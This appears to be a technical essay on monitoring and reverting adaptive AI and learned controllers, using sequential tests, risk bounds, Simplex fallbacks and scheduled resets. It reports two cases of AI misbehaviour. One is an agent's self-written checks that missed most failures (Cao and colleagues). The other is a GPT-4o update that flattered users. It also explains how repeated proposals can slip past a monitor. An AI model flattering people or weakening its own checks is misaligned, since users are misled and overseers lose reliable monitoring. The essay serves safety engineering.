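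For predictions, the maker can run the baseline in parallel. If the baseline and the adapted model both forecast when birds will attack a field, the monitor can score both against what the birds do. This works less well for actions. If the adapted policy drives past a café table where the frozen policy would have waited, nobody can observe how the rest of the frozen policy's trip would have gone.

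Scotti, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *Antifragility via Online Learning and Monitoring*, replaced the baseline with a simulation called a digital twin. They tested this on a simulated version of the sensor network DeltaIoT. The monitor applied the same actions to the network and its twin, then compared measurements such as energy use and packet loss. Because the actions were identical, a large difference pointed to a change in the network's conditions rather than in its policy. The manager then looked for a stored policy from similar conditions and trained a new one if it found none.

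The monitor's comparison of energy use could miss even abrupt changes. It raised no alarm when a central sensor failed or when a noisy one returned, and the monitor detected both events through other measurements. A twin also has to be accurate, and it does not show the maker whether another policy would do better.

The most convincing comparison comes from a reserved share of trips on which the baseline stays in control. Suppose the maker assigns 20% of trips to the frozen policy at random. If the two policies are equally good, a fifth of all rescues should come from those trips, on ice or in sunshine. If the adapted policy needs rescue twice as often, the share falls to

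0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 2) = 1/9

These two shares give a likelihood ratio that needs no assumption about the weather. A rescue from an adapted trip multiplies the ratio by (8/9)/0.8 = 10/9, and a rescue from a reserved trip multiplies it by (1/9)/0.2 = 5/9. If the policies are equally good, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 10/9 + 0.2 × 5/9 = 1, so a threshold of 100 again limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1%.

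This protection makes detection slower. Detecting a doubled rate takes about 163 rescues on average, or 4,500 trips if the rate rises from 2% to 4%. The version that assumes the 2% rate needs 580 trips. Splitting the trips equally would reduce the 4,500 to 2,700, while reserving only 5% of them would raise it to about 15,700. A fleet making 100,000 trips a month would complete 15,700 in five days, but one robot making 20 trips a day would need more than two years.

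Reserving trips for the frozen policy also worsens performance if the adaptation is good. In the icy month, assigning it 20,000 of 100,000 trips causes about 400 extra rescues. But the maker learns how well the frozen policy works in present conditions, which matters if the robot may have to return to it.

Routes have to be assigned to the two policies at random. If a dispatcher gives the frozen policy the easy routes, the comparison will favour it regardless of the weather. The two policies can also affect each other's results, for instance if the adapted robots have led café staff to stop moving their tables.

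### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Counting rescues is simple because every trip either needs one or does not, and the maker can choose two rates to compare. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a more general method for any measure of loss with known limits. The average loss to be expected from a model is its risk. Before release, the monitor calculates an upper confidence bound *U* on the risk from labelled test data. In service it calculates a lower bound *B* on the average risk since release, and updates it whenever new labels arrive. With *d* for the tolerated increase, the monitor raises an alarm when

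*B* > *U* + *d*

The lower bound is built to hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates. The method needs independent observations, but conditions can keep changing.

The average since release is slow to reflect harm that starts late. If the robot completes 10,000 trips with a 2% rescue rate and the rate then rises to 4%, the average does not pass 3% until after another 10,000 trips. The maker could restart the average at every adaptation, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats this as a change-detection problem, as CUSUM does, and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

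An average over all situations can also hide harm in one of them. In one of Li's tests, quality fell in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected this at any of three sampling rates, but a monitor that tested each topic separately did. If the robot's maker tests ten situations separately, each test needs a threshold of 1,000 instead of 100 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1%. Detection then takes about one and a half times as long.

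Podkopaev and Ramdas need true labels, even if these arrive late. But suppose only a person watching the video can judge whether the robot passed dangerously close to traffic. Reviewing every trip is too expensive, and a model that judges the videos will make mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its simplest form, their estimate is

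(model's rate on unreviewed trips) + (reviewers' rate − model's rate on reviewed trips)

Suppose the model flags 3% of 15,000 unreviewed trips. On 1,000 reviewed trips, people flag 4% and the model flags 3.2%, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. Adding that gap to the 3% gives an estimate of 3.8%. This correction removes the model's bias on average, however poor the model is. A better model makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm comes sooner.

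Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the images. At each step their monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the test.

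In a second test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The risk crossed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500 with unlabelled data and step 530 without it. Unlabelled data brought the alarm forward by only 30 or 40 steps, so most of the delay remained. The image test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is too high for many uses.

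Systems that adapt during use may receive no labels at all. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate such a model's error rate from its uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to its top answer. Using labelled data from before release, they choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones. They then measure the false warnings, which are cases where the original model exceeded the threshold but was right, as a share of all the labelled data. In service, they measure how often the model exceeds the threshold and subtract that share. If 20% of new inputs exceed the threshold and the share of false warnings was 6%, the error rate is at least 14%, provided false warnings have not become much more common.

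Adaptation distorts this signal because many methods train the model to be more confident. Schirmer and colleagues therefore test each adapted version on the old labelled data and choose a new threshold. This is probably why their monitor can detect collapse, even though a collapsed model may be entirely confident. Such a model is wrong on nearly all the labelled data, so the new threshold falls until almost every input counts as a likely error. When the researchers deliberately adapted a model too fast, it soon gave every image the same label, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

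With severe noise in the images, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It did not go off on the two streams where the risk remained acceptable. Simply using the uncertainty in place of the missing losses failed to detect the rise in risk in all but one of the cases tested.

The method also failed for two adaptation techniques that change only a model's last layer, until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure. Users could not have discovered this failure from the unlabelled data, because checking the method's main assumption requires labels. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the delay may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

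### Keeping the monitor independent

A monitor can miss a gradual decline if it keeps updating its baseline with recent data. Suppose it compares each month's rescue rate with the previous month's, and the rate rises by 0.25 percentage points a month, from 2% to 5% over a year. With 5,000 trips a month, the standard error of each comparison is about 0.34 points, so no single month looks alarming. A CUSUM test against the original 2% would probably raise an alarm within about five months.

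In the likelihood-ratio test, the monitor can use past trips to estimate how large the deterioration is without invalidating the bound on false alarms. It can replace 4% with any rate *q*, provided it chooses *q* before the trip. A rescue then multiplies *L* by *q*/0.02, and a clean trip multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/0.98. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1, so the bound still holds.

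*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a monitor that adapts what it measures. A measure fixed in advance quickly detects changes it suits, but may have almost no power to detect others. A monitor can safely learn what to look for as long as the standard of acceptable behaviour stays fixed.

That standard can change without anyone intending it. Developers often use one language model, the judge, to score another's answers, and the judge's supplier may update it without notice. A falling score may then mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of answers that people have scored and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these scores, so if they move, the judge has changed. If this check raises an alarm before the main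 monitor does, or within a set number of items after it, Li concludes that the judge changed.

Li tested this rule on two real changes to a judge. It correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs with a new judge version, and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring instruction. On a second task, summarising text, it was correct in all 240 runs with the stricter instruction. If the product and the judge change together, the rule attributes the result to the judge, so the developer still has to retest the product with a corrected judge.

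Independence also matters when the same agent writes the system and its monitor. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the improvement process kept a program only if it did its task better, and nothing rewarded reliable checks. When the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures that its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Programs written by three other models, all open-weight, still missed 84% to 100% of failures, so a clear instruction cannot reliably replace an outside monitor.

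The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had a related problem. Although people released it, the update had learned partly from users' reactions, as Composer does. According to OpenAI, its training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company then gave the candidate to a small number of users and looked at similar ratings, along with their preferences and patterns of use. These results and most of the tests on fixed sets of questions were favourable.

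If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more of it, and a trial that measures approval shows an improvement. Adding more users to the trial could not have revealed the problem. OpenAI, more cautiously, believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings probably amplified the effect.

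Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company decided to trust the users' response. The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the company saw that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, then fully restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for flattery and let testers' doubts block a release even when users' ratings are good.

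## When should the system revert, and when may it adapt again?

An alarm is evidence that behaviour has become worse, but reverting gives up whatever the system gained by adapting. If the harm is only financial, the maker can weigh it against those lost gains. If somebody could be hurt, the system has to revert while the baseline can still prevent the injury, which may leave only a fraction of a second.

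### The break-even rescue rate

Suppose the delivery robot's retrained policy finds shorter routes and saves 1 euro a trip, while each rescue costs 200 euros. The frozen policy needs rescue on 2% of trips. If the adapted policy needs it on a share *p* of trips, the gain per trip in euros is

1 − 200(*p* − 0.02)

This is zero at *p* = 2.5%, so *d* in the relative trigger *a* > *b* + *d* should be 0.5 percentage points. A policy with a 2.3% rescue rate is worth keeping even though it needs more rescues than the baseline, while one with a 4% rate loses 3 euros a trip.

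The maker has to estimate the rate, so the alarm threshold should reflect the costs of a false alarm and of a late one. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips a month and uses the CUSUM test described earlier, which looks for a rise from 2% to 4%. After a false alarm, the fleet uses the frozen policy for three days while engineers investigate, and loses a saving of 1 euro per trip on 10,000 trips. Suppose also that an update doubles the rescue rate once every million trips, and that each trip between that update and the alarm loses 3 euros. The table gives the approximate costs in euros per million trips.

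| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 526,300 | 1,700 | 528,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 3,500 | 8,800 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 4,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5,200 | 5,300 |

With a threshold of 100, false alarms would use up more than half of the million euros that adaptation saves. The best threshold is about 140,000, or about 14,000 if harmful updates were ten times as common. The maker can usually only guess how common harmful updates are, but a rough guess is good enough because the total cost changes little near its minimum.

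### Why injury has no price in this rule

The same formula would work with a price for injuries. If the maker valued a serious injury at 2 million euros, a saving of 1 euro a trip would justify one extra injury in every 2 million trips. Governments make similar calculations when they decide whether to build a crash barrier, but they spend public money to protect the same public. Here the maker keeps the saving, and the injured pedestrian never agreed to the exchange. A larger saving would justify more injuries, without limit.

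Collisions are also so rare that, in practice, people would be hurt long before the relative trigger fired. Preventing injuries therefore depends on the absolute trigger, which can act before a collision happens.

### The Simplex rule

Lui Sha made the case for the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. This is easy for a sorting program. If a fast but unproven program returns a list in the wrong order, a simple check will find the error, and a slow, proven program can sort the list again. A steering command is harder to check, because it may cause no immediate harm but leave a robot unable to stop a second later. Simplex therefore reverts if the next action could take the system outside the recoverable region before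 the next check.

Suppose the robot is heading for the kerb at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. On wet pavement it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the monitor checks it every 0.2 seconds. Braking takes 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres, and the robot can travel another 0.3 metres before the next check, so it must be at least 1.425 metres from the kerb for the monitor to wait safely. At 1.40 metres it could still stop if it braked immediately, but by the next check it would have only 1.10 metres left, less than the 1.125 metres it needs to brake.

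Checking twice as often would reduce the required distance by 0.15 metres, whereas halving the speed would reduce it to 0.43 metres. The calculation must also allow for the worst action the policy could take. For example, if the robot could go faster than 1.5 metres per second and accelerated at 1 metre per second squared until the next check, it would need 1.765 metres.

For more complicated systems, engineers can derive the rule from a barrier certificate, as Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) do in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. A barrier certificate is a function *h* of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that stays positive under the baseline if it starts positive. For the robot, with *D* for its distance from the kerb, *v* for its speed and *a* for its deceleration, a suitable function is

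*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*a*)

*h* stays constant while the robot brakes, because *D* and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, but it falls by 0.3 metres between checks while the learned policy drives at full speed. The monitor predicts *h* one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and reverts if the result is zero or less. It also reverts if the system could leave its operating limits during the step, because the error bound holds only within them.

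Damare and colleagues tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The solar panels' voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. With only the panels connected, a neural controller brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the baseline, so reverting too readily would sacrifice speed. To test whether the rule reverted too early, they used a controller that kept raising the voltage. The baseline took over after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have passed the limit.

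They also looked for small input disturbances that would mislead the neural controller. From 100,000 starting states in each of three network configurations, they found eight, six and five such disturbances. All 19 led to unsafe voltages when the neural controller worked alone, but none did when the baseline controller could take over.

### Returning control to a retrained controller

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) makes the return automatic and retrains the controller first. While the baseline controller runs the system, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates but does not carry out. Training penalises any proposal that would have led outside the recoverable region. The learned controller regains control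 when a simulation predicts no new takeover for a set number of steps, or when the system is far enough from the edge of the region. Returning control too early does not endanger the system, because the monitor still checks every action, but the baseline may soon have to take over again.

The researchers tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The baseline took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the learned controller about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the learned controller without the baseline from 1,000 starting points. The table gives the number of runs with each result.

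| Result | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Retraining made the rover safer at every stage, but at first the rover also ran out of time more often. The obstacles stayed in the same places, which made the test easier than a new environment would have been. Even so, eight runs ended in an unrecoverable action, so the rover still needed its baseline.

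A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. An excessive dose cannot be taken back, so the baseline turns the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the learned controller. The baseline had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600.

In an experiment on balancing a pole, controllers learned to avoid unrecoverable actions only when training penalised those actions. When the researchers instead replaced each unrecoverable action with the baseline's action and trained the controller on the replacement, the controllers still took unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. When they trained on the original action with a penalty, the controllers took none. A controller trained only on corrected examples never learns that its own choice was bad. Damare and colleagues later found that the baseline's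 actions were about as useful for retraining as simulated proposals, but their training data also included the penalised action that had caused the baseline to take over.

In the microgrid, retraining worked better when the baseline stayed in control for longer. With the shortest periods of baseline control, the retrained controllers still failed when started from some of the misleading states. They failed from none of them with longer periods, perhaps only because they had received more training. The researchers tested the controllers on the same states used for retraining, so the results don't show how they would handle new disturbances.

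### Checking a plan instead of proving a baseline

Proving that the baseline is safe may be infeasible if it is a neural network or a complicated planner. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no such proof for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under software control. At each step, the baseline proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's next action and ends in a state the system can safely stay in indefinitely. For the delivery robot, this might be "drive on for 0.2 seconds, then brake to a stop". The monitor simulates the sequence and, if it is safe, stores it and lets the robot carry out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the robot continues with the last sequence that passed.

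The system therefore always has a checked plan to follow. Mehmood and colleagues prove that it stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, if it starts with a safe plan and the checks are correct. They also prove that the learned controller stays in control throughout if all its actions are recoverable, the baseline always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor always accepts that plan.

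Tests of the design used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The baseline was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the closest approach was 175 feet using the networks alone and 1,602 feet with the checks, which required a separation of 1,500 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the checked system kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft more than 5,300 feet apart and pushed them much further off course than necessary.

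The checks depend on an accurate model and a fast computer. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. A slow check would make the system follow stored plans more often, but would not make it unsafe.

### Several baselines for one robot

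A system with several baselines can leave the learned controller in charge for longer, because only one baseline has to be able to recover from the current situation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a robot designed for work such as delivering parcels on pavements, which had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. One baseline was slower than the other but could recover from more situations. They calculated each baseline's recoverable region in advance for different ranges of path curvature. During a trip, the monitor used only the regions that applied to the curves immediately ahead, which gave the learned controller more room than a single region for all curves would have.

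An idealised simulation reversed the steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up. The robot never strayed more than 1 metre from its path, even though the monitor looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. When a baseline took over, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path if both baselines were available, and 0.41 or 0.39 metres off if only one was, depending on which.

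On the physical robot, the same one-step prediction allowed deviations of 5 to 11 metres. The model left out effects such as wheel slip. With ten steps, each baseline was safe on its own, but the pair broke the 1-metre limit on two of the three test curves, with deviations of up to 1.11 metres. Only a 15-step prediction, which covers 0.75 seconds, kept every set-up safe, and the largest deviation was 0.68 metres. If the robot at the kerb also had to predict 0.75 seconds ahead instead of 0.2, its required distance would rise from 1.425 to 2.25 metres.

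These trials had few takeovers, from 1 to 28 per set-up. Still, they suggest that makers should choose the safety margin on the real machine and test baselines in combination as well as separately. In three further runs on an urban track, with a neural controller in charge and a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief takeover per run.

### Replacing the learned part

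An adapting controller is in effect a new controller after every update, and repeating the whole safety argument each time would be impractical. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a purely theoretical draft paper, works out when the argument does not need to be repeated.

Statistical tests, a common kind of safety check, become less reliable if the planner can propose another action after a rejection. Suppose a test wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. If a planner proposes ten unsafe actions in turn, and the errors are independent, the chance that the test accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 attempts it is about 92%. This can happen even if the planner isn't designed to defeat the test, because many planners propose another action whenever one is rejected.

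Wan and colleagues prove that the monitor must instead control the chance that its whole set of permitted actions contains an unsafe one. For the delivery robot, that set could be every speed from which it can stop before the kerb. The chance of an accident is then at most the chance that the monitor misjudges the robot's situation plus the chance that the safety argument for the baseline is wrong. This limit holds for any learned policy, even if somebody replaces the policy during a trip. The policy must have no other way to control the motors, and it must not be able to bypass the monitor's limits, for example by reporting high confidence.

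Poor sensors restrict what any monitor can do. Let *u* be the chance of permitting an action in a situation where it is unsafe, and *r* the chance of refusing it in another where it is safe. If *q* measures how well the sensors can tell the two situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), then

*u* + *r* + *q* ≥ 1

If the robot cannot tell ice from dry pavement, *q* is zero. A monitor that permits full speed on ice at most 1% of the time must then refuse it on dry pavement at least 99% of the time. The robot can still drive at a speed that is safe on both.

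*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose AI models, because nobody can fully specify or analyse how those models behave. But the layer protects only against the dangers its designers defined, so a new delivery policy could pass the monitor's checks on every trip and still deliver half the parcels to the wrong address.

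### Switching back and forth

If the same condition governs both takeover and return, control can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the robot is 1.42 metres from the kerb at 1.5 metres per second, slightly less than the required 1.425 metres. The baseline takes over and brakes. At the next check the robot is 1.14 metres away at 1.3 metres per second and needs 1.105 metres, so control returns to the learned policy. If the policy holds that speed, the baseline has to take over again 0.2 seconds later.

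Rapid switching, or chattering, wears out motors and makes movement jerky. It can also make a system unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own. Suppose each switch can at worst double some measure of the error, and either controller then halves it every 0.5 seconds. After *n* switches that are *t* seconds apart, the error has changed by a factor of up to

2^(*n*(1 − 2*t*))

The error could grow 64-fold in ten switches if the system switched every 0.2 seconds, but it would halve between switches if the system switched every second. A minimum holding time of more than 0.5 seconds therefore prevents this kind of growth.

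The holding time should apply only to the baseline. If the learned controller also had a guaranteed minimum running time, the monitor could not interrupt it in an emergency.

Another remedy is to use separate thresholds for takeover and return. In Phan and colleagues' rover experiment, the baseline took over from a rover at top speed if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, but returned control only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. In the microgrid, the baseline returned control when *h* was large enough to stay positive for about *m* more steps at its current rate of change. With only the solar panels connected, the baseline kept control for an average of 7 steps at *m* = 2 and 16 at *m* = 4.

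A wider gap reduces switching but keeps the system on its slower controller for longer, and it may be unnecessary. Jäger and colleagues tried three return thresholds in simulation and found no systematic effect, probably because the recoverable regions extended well beyond all of them. They prevented endless switching between the two baselines by allowing a switch only to one that recovers faster.

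The relative trigger can also chatter, over weeks rather than fractions of a second. If the maker reverts the fleet when the estimated rescue rate reaches 2.5% and resumes adaptation as soon as the estimate falls below 2.5%, random variation in the estimate alone will switch the fleet back and forth.

### Resets on a fixed schedule

A system can also return to its baseline at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. The aircraft damper's gain took about 94 minutes to drift from 0.5 to the unstable value of 2. Resetting the gain to 0.5 every 30 minutes would keep it below 0.77 without a monitor. But if the gyroscope became twice as noisy, the gain would rise four times as fast and reach 2 in about 23 minutes, before the first reset.

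*RDumb* (2023), by Press and colleagues, applied scheduled resets to test-time adaptation. Its method adapts the model with an existing technique, ETA, and restores the original weights at fixed intervals. The paper compared this method with EATA, a version of ETA meant to prevent harm by restraining changes to the weights. One setting controls how many uncertain predictions the model ignores while it adapts. At the highest value tested, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance, but the accuracy of the model with resets did not.

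Resets worked well partly because ETA adapts quickly from scratch. If a model's accuracy climbs steadily from 40% to 60% in the 100 steps after each reset, resetting every 1,000 steps lowers its average accuracy by 1 percentage point, while resetting every 125 steps lowers it by 8. Press and colleagues tried six intervals between 125 and 2,000 steps, on types of image noise they had kept out of the main tests.

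Later papers criticise resetting at fixed intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points to the sharp loss of accuracy after each reset and argues that one interval is unlikely to suit every case. According to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a fixed schedule suits only benchmarks whose conditions change at regular intervals, and elsewhere a reset can come too early or too late. The paper's method resets when a warning measure departs from its long-term average, and it resets only part of the model to preserve more of what the model has learned.

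*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets the model when it detects drift, using two measures based on the model's predictions. This improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over the fixed schedule in nine runs of a million images each. The gain is useful, but it was measured at only one level of difficulty on one benchmark.

Triggered resets work only if the monitor detects the problem, which is hard when a collapsing model produces high-confidence outputs. A scheduled reset needs no detection, so it makes sense as a backup that limits how long undetected harm can last. The maker could revert on an alarm and also set a maximum time between resets. Neither kind of reset removes the cause, so a system that immediately resumes learning from the same data may repeat the failure.

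### Conditions for adapting again

After a fallback controller briefly takes over a microgrid, the adaptive controller can resume automatically because the monitor checks every action it takes. But if a robot reverted because of its rescue rate, the monitor might need hundreds of trips to detect the same fault again, so the robot's maker should keep adaptation switched off until somebody has found the cause.

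The alarm may have a cause other than the adaptation, such as ice, a faulty camera or a change in how staff record rescues, and retraining the policy would fix none of these. Running the old and new policies on the same simulated trips helps to distinguish these causes from a bad adaptation. If the new policy is worse and one of the last 64 updates is responsible, the maker can test the version halfway through the sequence, then keep halving the remaining range. This finds the bad update in six tests, provided that each test is long enough to give a clear answer. This search won't work if the harm came from many small changes, and removing a single update would not help. The fault then probably lies in the learning rule or the reward.

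The maker also has to quarantine the data the system collected after the harm began, including any notes in an agent's memory. Otherwise the robot that learned to pass café tables on the road side would learn that habit again.

It is better to quarantine the records than to delete them, because they help to explain the failure and can supply cases for later tests. The pole-balancing experiment suggests that they may also be useful for training once somebody has relabelled them, because they contain examples of the mistake. The café-table records, for example, could return to the training set with a large penalty for every pass too close to traffic.

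Finally, the corrected version has to pass an acceptance test that includes the situation where the old one failed. For rescues, the maker could require 95% confidence that the rate is below the break-even value of 2.5%. If the true rate is 2%, this takes about 2,800 trips with 56 rescues. The maker can run most of these trips in simulation, then test the version on a small share of real trips.

Attempts to adapt again after a reversion should count against the same limited error budget as ordinary updates. If the budget runs out, the robot can keep working with its frozen policy, but it loses 1 euro in savings per trip.

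## Why should the most safety-critical functions not adapt at all?

The delivery robot can keep working with its frozen policy if adaptation goes wrong, at a cost of 1 euro a trip. Some engineers would go further and never let certain functions adapt, such as the robot's emergency brake or the cut-off that stops the water heater from scalding someone. The argument has four premises:

1. Evidence of safety belongs to the version that engineers tested.
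2. Engineers cannot measure very rare failures in a practical amount of time.
3. Some failures leave no time to revert.
4. A fallback needs at least one part that does not change.

If all four premises are true of a function, each adaptation puts the function's safety evidence in doubt, nobody can replace that evidence in time, and the function may do harm before anything else can take over. But the premises are not equally true of every function, so the argument supports a narrower rule than a ban on all safety-related adaptation.

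### Evidence and versions

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that digital systems respond discontinuously to their inputs and fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A small change to a program can therefore drastically alter its behaviour for a few inputs and leave the rest untouched, and the old test results do not show which inputs those are. An engineer who has tested a steel beam, by contrast, can assume that a slightly thicker one will behave in nearly the same way.

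Evidence can also come from a proof, which can cover many versions at once, such as every combination of the water heater's gains within a safe range. Diemert and Weber classify adaptations largely by this difference between tests and proofs. Their four types depend on whether an adaptation can affect safety and on when somebody produces the evidence for the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use.

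| Type | Can it affect safety? | When does the evidence arise? | Water heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, non-interference | No | Before use | An independent cut-off prevents scalding, whatever the adaptive controller does |
| I, static assurance | Yes | Before use, for all intended conditions | The system chooses among ten sets of gains that are all safe |
| II, constrained assurance | Yes | Before use, for limited conditions that the system confirms during use | The system adopts stronger gains once it has confirmed that the incoming water is cold and fast |
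| III, dynamic assurance | Yes | Partly during use | The system generates a new neural network and tests it in simulation |

For a Type I system with ten sets of gains, the safety case must show that each set is safe, that the system cannot apply any other set, and that switching between sets is safe, since rapid switching can itself cause instability.

In the Type II example, the heater starts with cautious gains that suit a wide range of conditions. Suppose it serves a northern town where the water arrives quickly and at less than 2 °C. After observing the inflow for an extended period, the managing system concludes with high confidence that these conditions are consistent, adopts aggressive gains, and records the new conditions in its safety case. If the town later connects a warmer supply, the aggressive gains could overheat the water, so the designers have to show that the system would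 handle the change safely or that the change is unlikely enough. If they want the heater to respond by returning to the cautious gains, they would need to argue for that separately, because Diemert and Weber define Type II adaptations as ones that only tighten the conditions of use, and a return would loosen them.

For Type III, the designers can show in advance only that the adaptation is reasonably safe. The system adds its own simulation results to the safety case and keeps monitoring indicators such as the time the water spends near 90 °C. Some uncertainty remains about every network it installs, because automatic tests have limits.

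None of the four types is defined by whether the system learns. A learning algorithm could choose among the ten safe sets of gains, and a poor choice would slow the heating without making the water dangerous. A similar algorithm could generate neural network weights that nobody has examined. Diemert and Weber conclude that the role of learning matters more than its presence. The old evidence stays valid if the system chooses among options already shown to be safe, but not if it generates new ones. So the premise about versions holds for Type III adaptations and for any change that goes beyond what a proof covers.

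### Thirty million hours

Without a proof, engineers have to measure. If a function fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than *λ*, they need a failure-free test so long that a function with rate *λ* would pass it only 5% of the time. This gives

*T* = ln 20/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

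Testing for a rate of 1 failure in 10 million hours takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years for one unit. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47 million hours.

Two papers published in 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 1 in 10 million hours. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they tested a single copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. Such strict targets make sense for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure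 in 30 years.

They also calculate what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50% and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%.

Engineers cannot safely shorten the test by combining several programs, because the programs may fail together more often than expected. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a controller, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures really occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely reveal none. The engineers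 would then believe the system was over 300 times as reliable as it was. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. The Safety Critical Systems Club has a similar concern about machine-learning channels that share training data. Adaptive channels that learn from the same trips would probably pick up the same mistakes.

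### After a change

All of these figures assume that the function stays the same. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that a system whose failure rate varies during a mission would need even more testing, because engineers would have to measure the rate separately for each point in time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that when a programmer repairs a fault, "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded", and they see no way to restore confidence except running the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A change that a machine makes to itself deserves at least as much suspicion, since a programmer making a repair has usually found a fault and has some idea of its cause.

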